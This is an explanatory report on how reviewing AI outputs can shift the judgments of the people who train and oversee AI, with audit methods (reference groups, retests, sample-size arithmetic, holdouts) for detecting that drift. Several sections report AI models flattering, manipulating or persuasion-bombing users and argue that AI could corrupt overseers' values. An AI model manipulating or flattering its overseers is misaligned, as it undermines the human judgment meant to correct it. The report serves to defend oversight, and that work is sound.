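# Protecting the judgment of people who oversee AI: unexposed reference groups, drift audits, rotation and deliberation rules

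## How overseeing an AI can change the overseer

An overseer is anyone whose judgments train, approve or correct an AI system. For example, a rater marks the better of two answers to the same question, a reviewer approves or blocks an AI agent's next step, such as deleting a database, and a specialist corrects a faulty medical summary. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, a second model learns to predict which answers raters will prefer. The developer then adjusts the main system until its answers score well on those predictions, so the system produces more of what the raters favour.

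Much of what AI systems produce is now too long or too technical for one person to judge unaided, so overseers use AI to help them. A model summarises an output, lists its likely faults or argues for and against it, and the person decides. The person's judgment is the standard the systems have to meet, but much of what it is based on comes from those same systems.

AI help that only makes a judgment quicker to apply causes no trouble, but help that also changes the judgment can shift the standard towards whatever the systems already produce. Suppose that reviewers approve 80 out of 100 of a system's answers in spring and 90 in autumn (invented figures). The system may have improved, or six months of reading its answers may have shifted the reviewers' standards towards them. The approval rate is the same either way, and if developers keep training the system on the shifted judgments, its next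 version may push further in the same direction.

Exposure is contact with AI outputs that could change an overseer's judgments. It can be direct, as in review work, or indirect, through colleagues who have picked up an idea from an AI. Drift is a systematic change in judgments of the same cases over time. It can be good or bad, and it includes cases where a reviewer learns from an AI to spot a kind of software bug. Corruption is drift that the person had good reason to reject.

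### The argument that AI could corrupt human values

In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on the philosophy of AI, described two problems that Dai thought safety researchers were neglecting. The aim was partly to motivate a proposal that AI should learn from idealised humans. Both problems are based on an analogy with machine learning, where a trained model can fail badly on inputs unlike its training data and on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately found to trigger errors. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more robust. They may work well only in a small range of familiar situations and lead to bad behaviour outside it.

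On that view, an AI can corrupt people while trying to help them. It might give them power or put them in strange situations faster than their moral development can keep up. It might offer pleasures that some part of human motivation cannot resist, as video games and social media already do to a lesser degree. An AI trying to learn what people most want is in effect searching for inputs that produce a strong "yes", and some of those will be adversarial examples. It could also respond to a good-faith request for a moral argument with one that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai granted that new technology would cause some of this anyway, but expected AI to speed up such technology more than it speeds up the understanding of how to handle it.

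There is already evidence of a milder kind of unintended influence. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises work on flattering chatbots by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026. The flattery could make people less willing to take responsibility and repair a quarrel, while raising their trust in the chatbot.

Dai's other problem is deliberate manipulation. When many AI systems serve different owners, each owner has a reason to use AI to manipulate other people's values, even where the victims lose more than the owner gains. Dai claimed that attackers have the advantage. An attacker has a clear target and can easily test whether the person has adopted the belief or started acting as the attacker wished. A defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information and honest discussion, and nobody knows how to specify that difference.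 Cutting off all outside contact would work, but it would also stop the person's own moral development. People with simple, settled values can accept that loss and have their AI block every message that might change them, but people who are unsure what is right cannot.

Rohin Shah, then a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, replied that the analogy is weaker than it looks. Humans can reason explicitly and have some sense of what they know, so they should often notice when a case is strange. Shah expected snap judgments of value to go badly wrong in unfamiliar environments, but was not convinced that careful reasoning would. Dai answered that intuition and reasoning check each other, but that the check fails when both err in the same direction, as in wishful thinking, or when one produces enough confidence to override the other. Dai gave cults and conspiracy theories as examples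 of people exploiting such failures in others. Shah came to agree, on balance, that persuasive but wrong arguments probably exist, but pointed out that human reasoning has worked well in environments very different from the one in which it evolved.

Most of the proposed safeguards depend on cases where a person changes without noticing, but somebody else can find the change by comparing that person with other people or with earlier records. Another commenter posed a dilemma that omits these cases: either human values fail in ways that nobody can ever identify, and the problem has no solution, or people can identify the failures, and their full values were sound all along.

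Paul Christiano, who helped to develop training from human feedback, accepted most of Dai's account, including the point that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating values. They disagreed about how much priority the problem deserves. In a related exchange, Dai put the existential risk from well-meaning AI corrupting human values above 20%, assuming superhuman AI arrives within about two decades. Christiano judged work on the problem to be about a tenth as valuable as work on making AI systems try to do what people want, and would have been content with one researcher on value drift for every ten on that. Neither estimate rests on data. Christiano argued partly that the main obstacle is indifference, because most people give little thought to how their own preferences change. Indifference is less of an obstacle in oversight than in society at large, since an organisation that employs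 overseers can decide to address the problem.

### Measured influence on people who evaluate AI outputs

Dai argued from analogy. Researchers have since measured some of the influence directly, though seldom on people whose job is to oversee AI.

Professionals who doubt an AI's answer and question it about that answer are in the situation closest to oversight. Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Kate Kellogg of MIT and colleagues logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the replies. When consultants questioned a recommendation, the replies first added statistics in its favour. Replies to further questions contained apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, and later a widening mix of appeals to credibility, logic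 and rapport, but the recommendation stayed the same. Checking an answer inside the chat therefore exposed the consultants to more advocacy for it. Downes objects that GPT-4 is a 2023 model and that the task may have had no correct answer, in which case defending a recommendation is not a fault. The objection is fair. Walsh also reports only the tactics in the replies, not how far the consultants' opinions moved or whether any change lasted.

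*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant rated their view of a public policy, an investment or a nutritional supplement on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then chatted with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, while others turned over cards with short written arguments. Both the chats and the cards favoured one side. Everyone then gave their view again. Among people whose first investment choice went against the favoured side, 35% switched after reading the cards, 62% after chatting with a model that had a hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive, and 65% after chatting with a model instructed to use manipulative tactics.

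The effect varied with the subject. On public policy, 31% crossed over after the cards and 46% after a chat with the model that had only the goal. On supplements, that model did no better than the cards, and only the manipulative version beat them, by 55% to 46%. The participants were crowd workers, and the funds and supplements were invented, so nobody could have held a firm view about them. An expert judging familiar material might well move less. Moody, reporting similar experiments in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, notes that people in daily life can decline to engage, and that few give an opposing view the 14 minutes of conversation those experiments required on average. But an overseer cannot decline to engage, because the job requires reading the output.

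The manipulative instructions changed the model's wording far more than its effect. In the policy conversations, 30% of replies under those instructions contained tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt, against 9% without them, yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people's views they changed. Screening out manipulative phrases would probably have left most of the influence in place. Such phrases were also hard to recognise. On a set of difficult cases, the automated judge that Akbulut and colleagues built matched human labels only 57% of the time, and in a small check experts agreed with lay readers no better than chance. Counting changed minds was simple by comparison, much as Dai's claim about attack and defence would predict. Defenders can use this easy test as well as attackers, because anyone who knows what overseers thought before exposure can see that their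 views have changed without deciding which message was manipulative.

An overseer's drift would show up in cases the AI has not yet answered, as well as in opinions on the question under discussion. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested for this in a series of experiments with 1,401 people. In one experiment, 50 people glanced at arrays of 12 faces and said whether each array looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half were more sad, and the participants said "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their answers said it 65% of the time, because it exaggerated the small bias in noisy data. A new group of 50 first judged arrays alone, then judged more arrays and saw the network's answer after giving each of their own. Their "more sad" rate rose from 49.9% to 56.3%, and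 reached 61.4% in the last block of trials. They answered before seeing the network's answer for the same array, so they had absorbed its tendency rather than copied its answers. Another group, who saw other people's answers instead, showed no such rise.

That experiment measured the circle described above on a small scale. Human judgments trained a system, and the system then changed human judgments. The influence can also be benign. In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right, and after working with an accurate algorithm their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. But they thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, when the two effects were equally large. An employer who asks overseers whether the AI has affected them should therefore not put much weight on the answer.

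None of these studies measured lasting change. Akbulut and colleagues took their second measurement immediately after the conversation. Glickman and Sharot showed that influence carried over from one case to the next while exposure continued, but they left the question of whether it lasts after exposure ends to further research. These experiments therefore don't show whether the effects would grow much larger over months of daily oversight or fade overnight.

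### Kinds of change

In an invented example, a panel reviews the same 100 answers twice and approves 60 in January and 70 in June. The ten extra approvals could have several causes, which call for different responses.

Some of the rise in approvals may be random variation. People give different verdicts on the same case on different days, even when nothing relevant has changed. The size of this variation is the noise floor. If the panel's total often varies by eight or ten approvals, a rise of ten is weak evidence that the panel's judgment has changed.

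Background drift is drift that would have happened without any exposure to AI. For example, a scandal in the news may have made the panel stricter about medical advice, or practice may have made it more lenient about style. Induced drift is the part that exposure to AI caused, and the safeguards target this part. Separating the two requires a point of comparison, such as a group of similar people who have stayed away from AI, because a single panel's before-and-after scores show only the total drift. If the comparison group's approvals rose from 60 to 66 over the same months, the natural reading, leaving noise aside, is that six points of the panel's ten-point rise were background drift and four were induced drift.

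Comparing overseers with a less exposed group removes any drift the two groups share. This is useful when the shared drift has nothing to do with AI, but it also removes any AI influence that reached both groups. Suppose the overseers' judgments shifted by ten points and the comparison group's by six, so the comparison shows an effect of four points. If two of the comparison group's six points came from AI-written articles that everybody reads, exposure to AI actually moved the overseers by six points. If AI-written text had caused all the drift and moved both groups equally, the comparison would show no effect.

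A panel's average can also hide the capture of one individual. If one member of a panel of ten moves by 30 points and the others don't move, the average moves by only three, which may be well within the noise. Dohnány and colleagues, writing about psychiatric risk, describe how prolonged chatbot use might capture a vulnerable person, as the chatbot's tendencies and the user's own biases reinforce each other and the user becomes more isolated from other people. One captured overseer matters a great deal if that person has the final say, or if a manipulator can choose whom to target. Finding such a person requires examining each overseer's results separately.

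### The proposed safeguards

Some of the proposals compare overseers with something that exposure to the AI has not affected, which can show that the overseers' judgment has changed. The others organise the work so that less change builds up. Few of the proposals have been tested on people who oversee AI, and most of the evidence comes from psychology, social media experiments, auditing and exam scoring.

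- A reference group consists of people whom an organisation keeps from exposure so that it can compare the overseers' judgments with theirs.
- A drift audit is a planned comparison of current judgments with a reference group or with a snapshot, which is a dated record of how an overseer or panel judged a fixed set of cases.
- A modelled reference is a prediction, usually by a computer model, of what an unexposed overseer would have judged.
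- Rotation moves people out of oversight work after a set period, to limit the influence that accumulates in any one of them.
- A deliberation protocol lays down who sees what, who speaks when and how a group reaches its judgment.

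## How much moral judgments vary without any influence

To tell whether a panel has drifted or is only as inconsistent as usual, an auditor needs to know how much people's judgments of the same case usually vary. This usual variation, the noise floor, also determines how many judgments an audit needs, and so whether an organisation can afford to look for small changes.

Psychologists measure consistency by asking the same people the same questions twice. They usually summarize the results with test-retest reliability, the correlation between the two sets of answers. It is near 0 when the first answers don't help predict the second and 1 when they predict them perfectly. By convention, about 0.70 is adequate. But if every overseer became exactly one point stricter on every case, the correlation would still be 1, so high reliability is no evidence that a panel's standards have stayed the same.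 Auditors also need to know how many judgments changed, and in which direction.

### Moral dilemmas a week apart

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave six sacrificial dilemmas to 288 people, nearly all British. In each story, one person's death would save five others. Participants rated the act from 1 (definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not), with 4 as the neutral midpoint. They rated the same acts again 6 to 8 days later, with the characters renamed to make the stories harder to recognise.

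The correlation between ratings in the two sessions was 0.66. About half of the ratings changed, usually by a point or two. In 14% of cases the person crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the other way. The rate of these reversals varied by dilemma and was much the same when 241 of the participants came back for a third session a week later.

| Act that costs one life | Reversals, sessions 1 to 2 | Reversals, sessions 2 to 3 |
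|---|---|---|
| Diverting poison gas from five workers towards one | 20% | 16% |
| Luring a shark from five swimmers towards one | 16% | 17% |
| Killing a fellow hostage so that the rest can escape | 16% | 15% |
| Smothering a crying baby to hide a group from soldiers | 12% | 10% |
| Pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway railway car | 10% | 7% |
| Killing a patient whose organs would save five others | 8% | 6% |

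The average reversal covered 3.6 points of the scale, which is more than a small shift around the midpoint. Just over half of the participants reversed at least one of their six judgments, so the reversals did not come from only a few careless people.

Some participants who reversed a judgment might have reconsidered it for good reasons. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong could check this in the third session. A reasoned change should last, but the odds of a reversal were about five times as high for judgments that had already been reversed as for other judgments. People who scored high on a test of open-minded thinking reversed no more often than others. Only 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about a dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, and they accounted for about a fifth of the reversals. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that such self-reports are weak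 evidence, but all three checks suggest that most of the reversals were noise. The participants may have wavered, or they may have answered the online survey without much care. Both produce the same scatter in the judgments, so an auditor can treat them alike.

This sort of noise does not seem to grow much with time. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) compared the dilemmas with data from 127 people who had rated general moral statements, such as whether it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money. After two and a half years, 13 to 20% of those ratings had reversed, depending on the topic, which is hardly more than for the dilemmas after a week. *Moralized Rationality* reports a similar result for a questionnaire on whether people see relying on logic and evidence as a moral matter, with a reliability of 0.75 after two months and 0.79 after four. An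 organisation could therefore estimate its noise floor by retesting after about a week and use that figure, with some caution, for comparisons a year apart.

### Kidney allocation over many sessions

It takes more than two sessions to learn which answer a person usually gives, because two can only show whether the answer changed. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) ran up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of fictional patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in details such as the years of life they stood to gain and the time they had already waited. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details in a new order. Like raters, the participants chose between two options, but they were lay people with no stake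 in the result. The analysis covers 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

Boerstler and colleagues counted how often people departed from their own usual choice. On easy pairs, where more than 99% of all choices agreed, people did so about 1% of the time or less. On hard pairs, which divided the participants, the rate was 10 to 14% (the abstract gives 10 to 18%). Some people never departed from their usual choice on the hard pairs, while others split their choices evenly between the two patients. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger study were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

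The closer the choice between two patients, the less consistent people tended to be. To measure closeness, the researchers estimated from each person's choices how much weight that person gave to each detail, then used those weights to score both patients and compared the scores. Haste doesn't explain the inconsistency. On one hard pair, people took longer on average when they departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds) than when they kept to it (9.1 seconds).

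Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, used a similar design with 404 people who each completed three to five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual choice 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when seven of the eight details favoured the same patient, and clearly less consistent when some details favoured one patient and some favoured the other.

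Keswani and colleagues also looked for changes in the rule behind the choices. They fitted a simple statistical model to each person's 60 choices in a session, then compared the predictions of models from different sessions on 10,000 new pairs. Their measure is the agreement beyond chance:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models agreed on 85% of pairs when chance alone would give 50%, the score would be 0.70 (invented figures). The scores fell slightly as the time between sessions grew. Many participants came to rely more on the detail that mattered most to them and less on the rest. They may have been tired or may have worked out what they really thought, and the data don't show which. Their way of judging changed systematically within two weeks without any AI influence. Overseers who judge hundreds of similar cases may well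 simplify their rules too, and an auditor with nothing to compare them to could easily blame the AI for the change.

Models fitted to 60 choices are rough, however, and they exaggerate how much people change. Boerstler and colleagues had tested a similar comparison on an artificial decision-maker that always followed one rule. Models of its choices in different sessions still agreed only 89% of the time. For real people the figure was 80%, so about half of their apparent inconsistency could have come from the fitting. Models of two different people agreed 73% of the time, not much less often than two models of the same person.

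### Converting one measure into another

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's 14% and the 12 to 14% on hard pairs in Boerstler and colleagues' larger study measure different things. The first is the share of dilemma judgments that differ between two sessions, and the second is the share of answers in the kidney study that depart from a person's usual one.

To convert between them, let *q* be the probability that someone gives their less common answer. Two sessions disagree when the person gives that answer in one and their more common answer in the other, which has a probability of 2*q*(1 − *q*). At *q* = 12%, sessions disagree 21% of the time.

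That holds for one person, or for a group of equally consistent people. Disagreement is lower in a mixed group with the same average *q*, because the curve flattens as *q* approaches one half and very inconsistent people add less disagreement than their *q* would suggest. With the spread of about 14 percentage points that Boerstler and colleagues found between people, an average *q* of 12% gives disagreement of 17 or 18%. On hard cases, we can therefore expect roughly 14 to 18% of yes-or-no judgments to flip between two sessions when nothing relevant has changed.

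### Inconsistency in ratings of AI outputs

None of those participants was overseeing an AI. The few retests of people who rate AI outputs give very different figures.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI answers to their own questions and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when their first preference was strong and 59% when it was slight. These judgments changed much more often than those in the kidney studies, but the sample is tiny, and some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other answer.

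In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), by contrast, annotators compared pairs of AI responses in form and meaning on a five-point scale. When they rated some of the pairs again after a long delay, no rating moved by more than one point. One point is a wide margin on a five-point scale, but it makes sense that people are more consistent when they describe two texts than when they decide which they like better.

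Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two existing collections of ratings for cases where one person had scored nearly the same thing twice. In one collection, 20% of these pairs had scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. With a range this wide, an organisation can't rely on published figures for how much judgments normally vary, and has to retest its own overseers on its own material.

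### Random flips and net shifts

A panel's approval rate can stay nearly the same even when its members change many of their individual judgments. Suppose that overseers judge 1,000 cases twice and flip on 160 of them (invented figures). If nothing has influenced them, about 80 flips will go from "reject" to "approve" and about 80 the other way. The two numbers will differ somewhat by chance, but in 95% of such audits the difference will be no more than about 25, which changes the approval rate by 2.5 percentage points.

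If 105 of the flips go towards approval and 55 away from it, the overseers are as consistent as before, with 160 flips in both cases, but approvals rise by 50, or five percentage points. The imbalance is evidence of drift, but an auditor has to judge it against the noise, measured by the number of flips. In a set of only 100 cases with 16 flips, chance can easily move the total by eight approvals, so a rise from 60 to 70 would barely stand out.

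Adding more raters reduces noise but not a shift that moves them in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate this for raters whose preferences change under stress. If a fifth of all judgments come from stressed raters, and stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer, the overall rate of choosing it rises by three points, whether there are a hundred raters or ten thousand. The paper proposes a hypothesis and has no data from raters, but the same arithmetic applies to influence from an AI.

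### How many judgments a test needs

McNemar's test is the standard method for paired yes-or-no judgments. It ignores the cases on which people gave the same answer twice and compares the number of flips in each direction. Zarathu's *mcnemar 2 sided*, a page for calculating sample sizes, gives a formula that R. J. Connor published in 1987. When the shift is small compared with the number of flips, the formula reduces to:

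*n* = 7.84 × *d* / *s*²

Here *n* is the number of pairs, *d* is the share of pairs that flip, and *s* is the net shift. Each pair is one overseer's judgments of the same case on two occasions. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none.

If 16% of judgments flip, detecting a five-point shift requires 7.84 × 0.16 / 0.05², or about 500 pairs. Detecting a two-point shift requires about 3,140, because halving the shift quadruples the number of pairs. Published versions of this calculation differ, and *Power and sample size evaluation for the mcnemar test* traces the differences mainly to how each version treats the variance. The choice hardly matters at these sizes. For the five-point shift, Connor's full formula gives 500 pairs and the short formula used above gives 502.

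Both versions assume that the pairs are independent, which is unrealistic when each overseer judges many cases. An overseer who has become more lenient, or is in a good mood that day, will approve more cases in general. The usual correction multiplies the number of pairs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of cases per overseer and *ρ* is the correlation between one overseer's changes on different cases. With 80 cases each and an invented correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1 + 79 × 0.05 = 4.95. Detecting a two-point shift then takes about 15,500 pairs, or 194 overseers, while detecting a five-point shift takes 31 or 32 overseers.

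Giving each overseer more cases does little to make up for a small panel. If each judged 160 cases instead of 80, reliably detecting a two-point shift would still take 175 overseers, and with the same correlation, no number of cases would reduce that below 157. A panel of ten, with 80 cases each, can reliably detect only shifts of about nine points. If the audit compares the panel with a separate group, the noise in that group's judgments roughly doubles the variance, so the audit needs even more overseers.

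Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply the same correction to raters who share an employer and working conditions, and note that nobody has directly measured how strongly such raters' judgments correlate. The result depends heavily on that correlation. In their illustration, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 provide only as much information as 48 independent raters.

The correction suits conclusions about overseers in general. A smaller correction is enough for an organisation that only wants to know whether its own ten overseers have moved, because real differences in how far each of them moved are then part of what it is measuring, not noise. Moods and events on the day of the test can still distort the results, especially if they affect the whole panel at once. Spreading the judgments over several days is an easy precaution.

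Large changes in one person are much easier to detect. In another invented example, an overseer judges 80 cases twice, with 30 judgments flipping towards approval and 6 away from it. That is a net shift of 30 percentage points, and chance would produce such an imbalance less than once in 10,000 tests. A test on the average of a panel of ten would miss it. However, testing each overseer separately produces more false alarms. With a 5% risk for each of ten overseers, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%, so the auditor needs a stricter threshold. Knowing each person's usual inconsistency also helps, because it varied widely among participants in the kidney studies.

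### Ways to lower the noise floor

An auditor can reduce the noise by asking about each case more than once. Suppose each overseer judges a case three times on each occasion and the audit uses the majority answer. If an overseer gives the less usual answer 12% of the time, it will be the majority answer only 4% of the time, and the majority answers from two occasions will differ in about 8% of cases, compared with 21% for single answers. This reduces the number of cases the audit needs but not the total work, because each case takes three times as many judgments, so it is mainly worth doing when suitable cases are scarce.

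The calculation also assumes that people judge afresh each time. If they remember the case and repeat their earlier answer, the noise floor will look lower than it is. Changing names and order, as in the dilemma and kidney studies, reduces this risk. Repetition could also alter the judgment itself. *True and Moral by Repetition* hypothesizes that people condemn a stereotype less after repeated exposure to it, in line with earlier work on a "moral-repetition effect". If the same happens with harmful AI outputs, an audit that keeps showing overseers the same examples could make them more lenient and so cause some of the drift it measures.

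Auditors can also leave out the least consistent overseers, but that can change the result as well as the noise. In one of the collections that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, the less consistent half of the annotators rated content 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale than the other half did. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and harm ratings may be arithmetic, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Even so, an auditor who excludes people between two rounds could create an apparent shift when no overseer's judgment had changed, so any exclusions should apply to both rounds.

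The simplest way to reduce the noise is to use easier cases. After its retest, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its model only on strong preferences because slight ones were too unstable. That is reasonable for a model that has to learn clear preferences, but in a drift audit it removes the cases most likely to reveal a change. If an AI slightly alters how much weight an overseer gives to, say, politeness over accuracy, the overseer's verdict will change only where the two options were already close. In work on learning people's values, Boerstler and colleagues similarly point out that hard cases are the least stable but also the most informative about where a person draws the line.

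Using easy cases to reduce noise can make an influence much harder to detect. Suppose an influence moves approvals by 4 points on hard cases, where 21% of judgments flip, and by 0.2 points on easy ones, where 2% flip (the shifts are invented). By the sample-size formula, before any correction for clustering, detecting the influence takes about 1,030 pairs on hard cases and about 39,200 on easy ones, because the shift shrinks by more than the noise does.

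If an audit picks its hard cases by how much the overseers disagreed in the first round, that disagreement will tend to shrink in the second, because extreme disagreement is partly luck. This may have happened in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), where two annotators again scored 250 texts for how subjective they were, including many on which their first scores had been far apart. Their new scores agreed better with each other's than with their own earlier ones. The two may have come to understand the task in the same way, but some of the convergence would have occurred regardless. An auditor could mistake such convergence for drift, or for a sign that an AI had made the overseers think alike. Keswani and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing their repeated cases from a pilot study, and an organisation can do the same by running a pilot with people who will not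 take part in the audit.

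## Comparing overseers with people who have not been exposed to AI

A panel that retests its own members can learn that their judgments have moved, but not why. To find out how much of the movement AI caused, an organisation can keep a reference group and run a randomised experiment alongside the ordinary work:

1. Recruit one pool of people who are qualified for either kind of work and willing to do it.
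2. Draw lots. Some review AI outputs, and the rest do similar work without AI, such as reviewing answers written by people.
3. Before anyone starts, ask both groups to judge the same set of cases without AI help.
4. Ask them to judge the cases again after, say, six months, under the same conditions.
5. Subtract the reference group's change from the overseers' change.

Assigning people to the two groups by lot matters because people who volunteer to work with AI probably differ from people who avoid it, and might have drifted differently anyway. Giving both groups similar work matters because reviewing changes people even without AI. Keswani and colleagues' participants simplified their rules within two weeks without any AI, so if the reference group did no reviewing, the effects of practice and boredom would look like the influence of AI.

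Economists call the subtraction difference-in-differences:

induced drift = (exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before)

Suppose the overseers approve 60% of the cases in January and 69% in July, while the reference group goes from 60% to 64% (invented figures). The reference group's rise of 4 percentage points is background drift. Subtracting it from the overseers' rise of 9 points leaves 5 points of induced drift.

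Subtracting the unexposed group's change from the overseers' change isolates the effect of AI only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without it. Random assignment makes that a fair assumption at the start, but later events can still make the groups diverge. If managers send stricter guidelines only to the overseers, the effect of those guidelines would be mistaken for an effect of AI, so both groups need the same guidelines and training. Even then, the comparison can't reveal AI influence that reaches both groups.

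Subtracting the reference group's average change from the overseers' average change gives an average effect, which may be zero if AI makes some overseers stricter and others more lenient. It also can't show how AI changed a particular overseer, because we can't observe how that person would have changed without AI. But the reference group does show how far individuals drift without AI. To use invented figures, if none of its members moved by more than 12 points, an overseer who moved by 30 deserves a closer look.

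A reference group also makes the audit noisier, because the difference between the two groups' changes contains the noise of both. If the groups are the same size, each has to supply twice as many judgments as a single-group test needs, which makes four times as many in total. Detecting a five-point shift then takes about 1,000 pairs of judgments from each group, compared with 500 in a single-group test. With 80 cases per person and the same invented correlation as before, each group needs about 62 people, compared with 31 in a single-group test.

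An organisation with many overseers can use a smaller reference group. If it tests 310 overseers, their average is steady enough that the reference group needs only about 35 unexposed people.

### Large holdouts at Twitter and Facebook

Online companies have kept far larger groups apart for years. When Twitter began to rank posts by their predicted relevance to each user in 2016, it left a random 1% of users worldwide, known as a holdout, on the old feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) used this holdout to measure how much further the ranking spread political posts. In Canada, people with the ranked feed were 167% more likely than people in the holdout to see posts from the Conservatives, and 43% more likely to see posts from the Liberals. In six of the seven countries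 studied, the ranking increased the reach of the largest mainstream party of the right more than that of its counterpart on the left.

These figures describe what people saw. The study did not measure whether anyone's opinions or values had changed, although the holdout, with nearly two million daily active accounts, would have been ideal for this. Even without a survey from before 2016, a single survey of both groups could have measured the change, because random groups of that size start out almost identical.

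Two of the study's limitations would also apply to an audit of overseers. People in the holdout still saw posts that others had found through the ranked feed, so Huszár and colleagues expect their figures to understate the effect. Twitter also used differences between the groups to improve the ranking, so the treatment kept changing in response to the experiment. An AI developer that adjusted its models whenever it found drift would have the same problem, because each new comparison would measure the effect of a different mixture of models.

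Research on Facebook's holdout group measured something closer to an attitude. The company keeps ads out of the News Feed of a random group of users, roughly 14.5 million people according to Kellogg Insight's *Everyone hates ads on social media. Or do they?* In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) used an experiment that involved deactivating accounts to measure how much Facebook was worth to 53,083 users, some with ads and some without. Both groups valued it at about $31 or $32. With a sample that large, this is good evidence that years of ads had little net effect on how people valued the site.

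### Stopping AI use compared with never starting

People who have never used AI are becoming hard to find. An experiment on X (formerly Twitter) gives organisations a reason to be cautious about using former overseers, or staff who agree to give up AI, as the reference group instead.

In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes an experiment that paid American users to spend about seven weeks on one of the two, chosen at random. Before the assignment, 76% of the participants were using the ranked feed. The assignment meant that some people switched the algorithm on, some switched it off and the rest kept what they had. A total of 4,965 people completed the final survey.

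Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic feed moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed. The shift was small relative to the usual differences between people, but it showed up in individual answers. For example, 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, against 20% of those who stayed. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect, as people who left the algorithmic feed differed from those who kept it by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

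The accounts that people followed explain part of this. Users who switched the algorithm on began following more conservative activists, and their chronological feeds contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who later turn the algorithm off still follow and read those accounts. Gauthier and colleagues point out that earlier experiments in which people left Facebook altogether did find political effects. Leaving the site cuts people off from the accounts as well as the algorithm.

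The study compared two groups of users who had already chosen different feeds, rather than switching the algorithm on and then off for the same people. The difference in results remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but people who actively choose a chronological feed may still react differently for reasons that nobody recorded.

Former overseers may keep what they picked up from AI, such as a checklist or a habit of trusting a certain style of answer. Suppose AI has shifted current overseers' judgments by five points, and former overseers retain three points of that shift. Comparing the two groups would show an effect of only two points.

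Experiments with AI advice have shown some of this persistence. In one experiment from *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), 199 people sorted images of fictitious tissue samples into healthy and diseased. Half of them saw an AI's recommendation, which was always wrong for one type of sample. They misclassified 35% of those samples, compared with 6% in the group without AI. Both groups then sorted more images unaided. The group that had used AI still misclassified 18% of the same type, compared with 5% in the other group, so nearly half of the gap remained. In a further experiment, errors fell only from 37% to 33% when the AI was taken away.

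Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, found no such carry-over. Fifty-one high-school students judged 50 knee X-rays in two sessions 28 days apart, one with AI help and one without, in random order. Using the AI first made no detectable difference to the later session. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect, and this AI erred about equally often in both directions, so there was little consistent bias to pick up. Still, the influence of a single session may well fade within a month. Neither experiment shows whether the influence of months of daily work would fade as easily.

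Giving up AI can also change people in ways unrelated to losing its influence on their judgment. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely and met more people in person, and the difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after they could use AI again. A reference group of abstainers might drift because its members talk to each other more. The subtraction would count that drift as an effect of AI, even if no AI output had persuaded anyone.

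### Separating lasting change from momentary influence

An overseer who approves more answers while an AI's summary is on the screen may have permanently changed how they judge answers, or may only be relying on the summary. Online companies face the same problem when they study users' habits. If Google shows more ads, people have more ads to click on, but over the months they may also learn to ignore them, and raw click counts combine the two effects.

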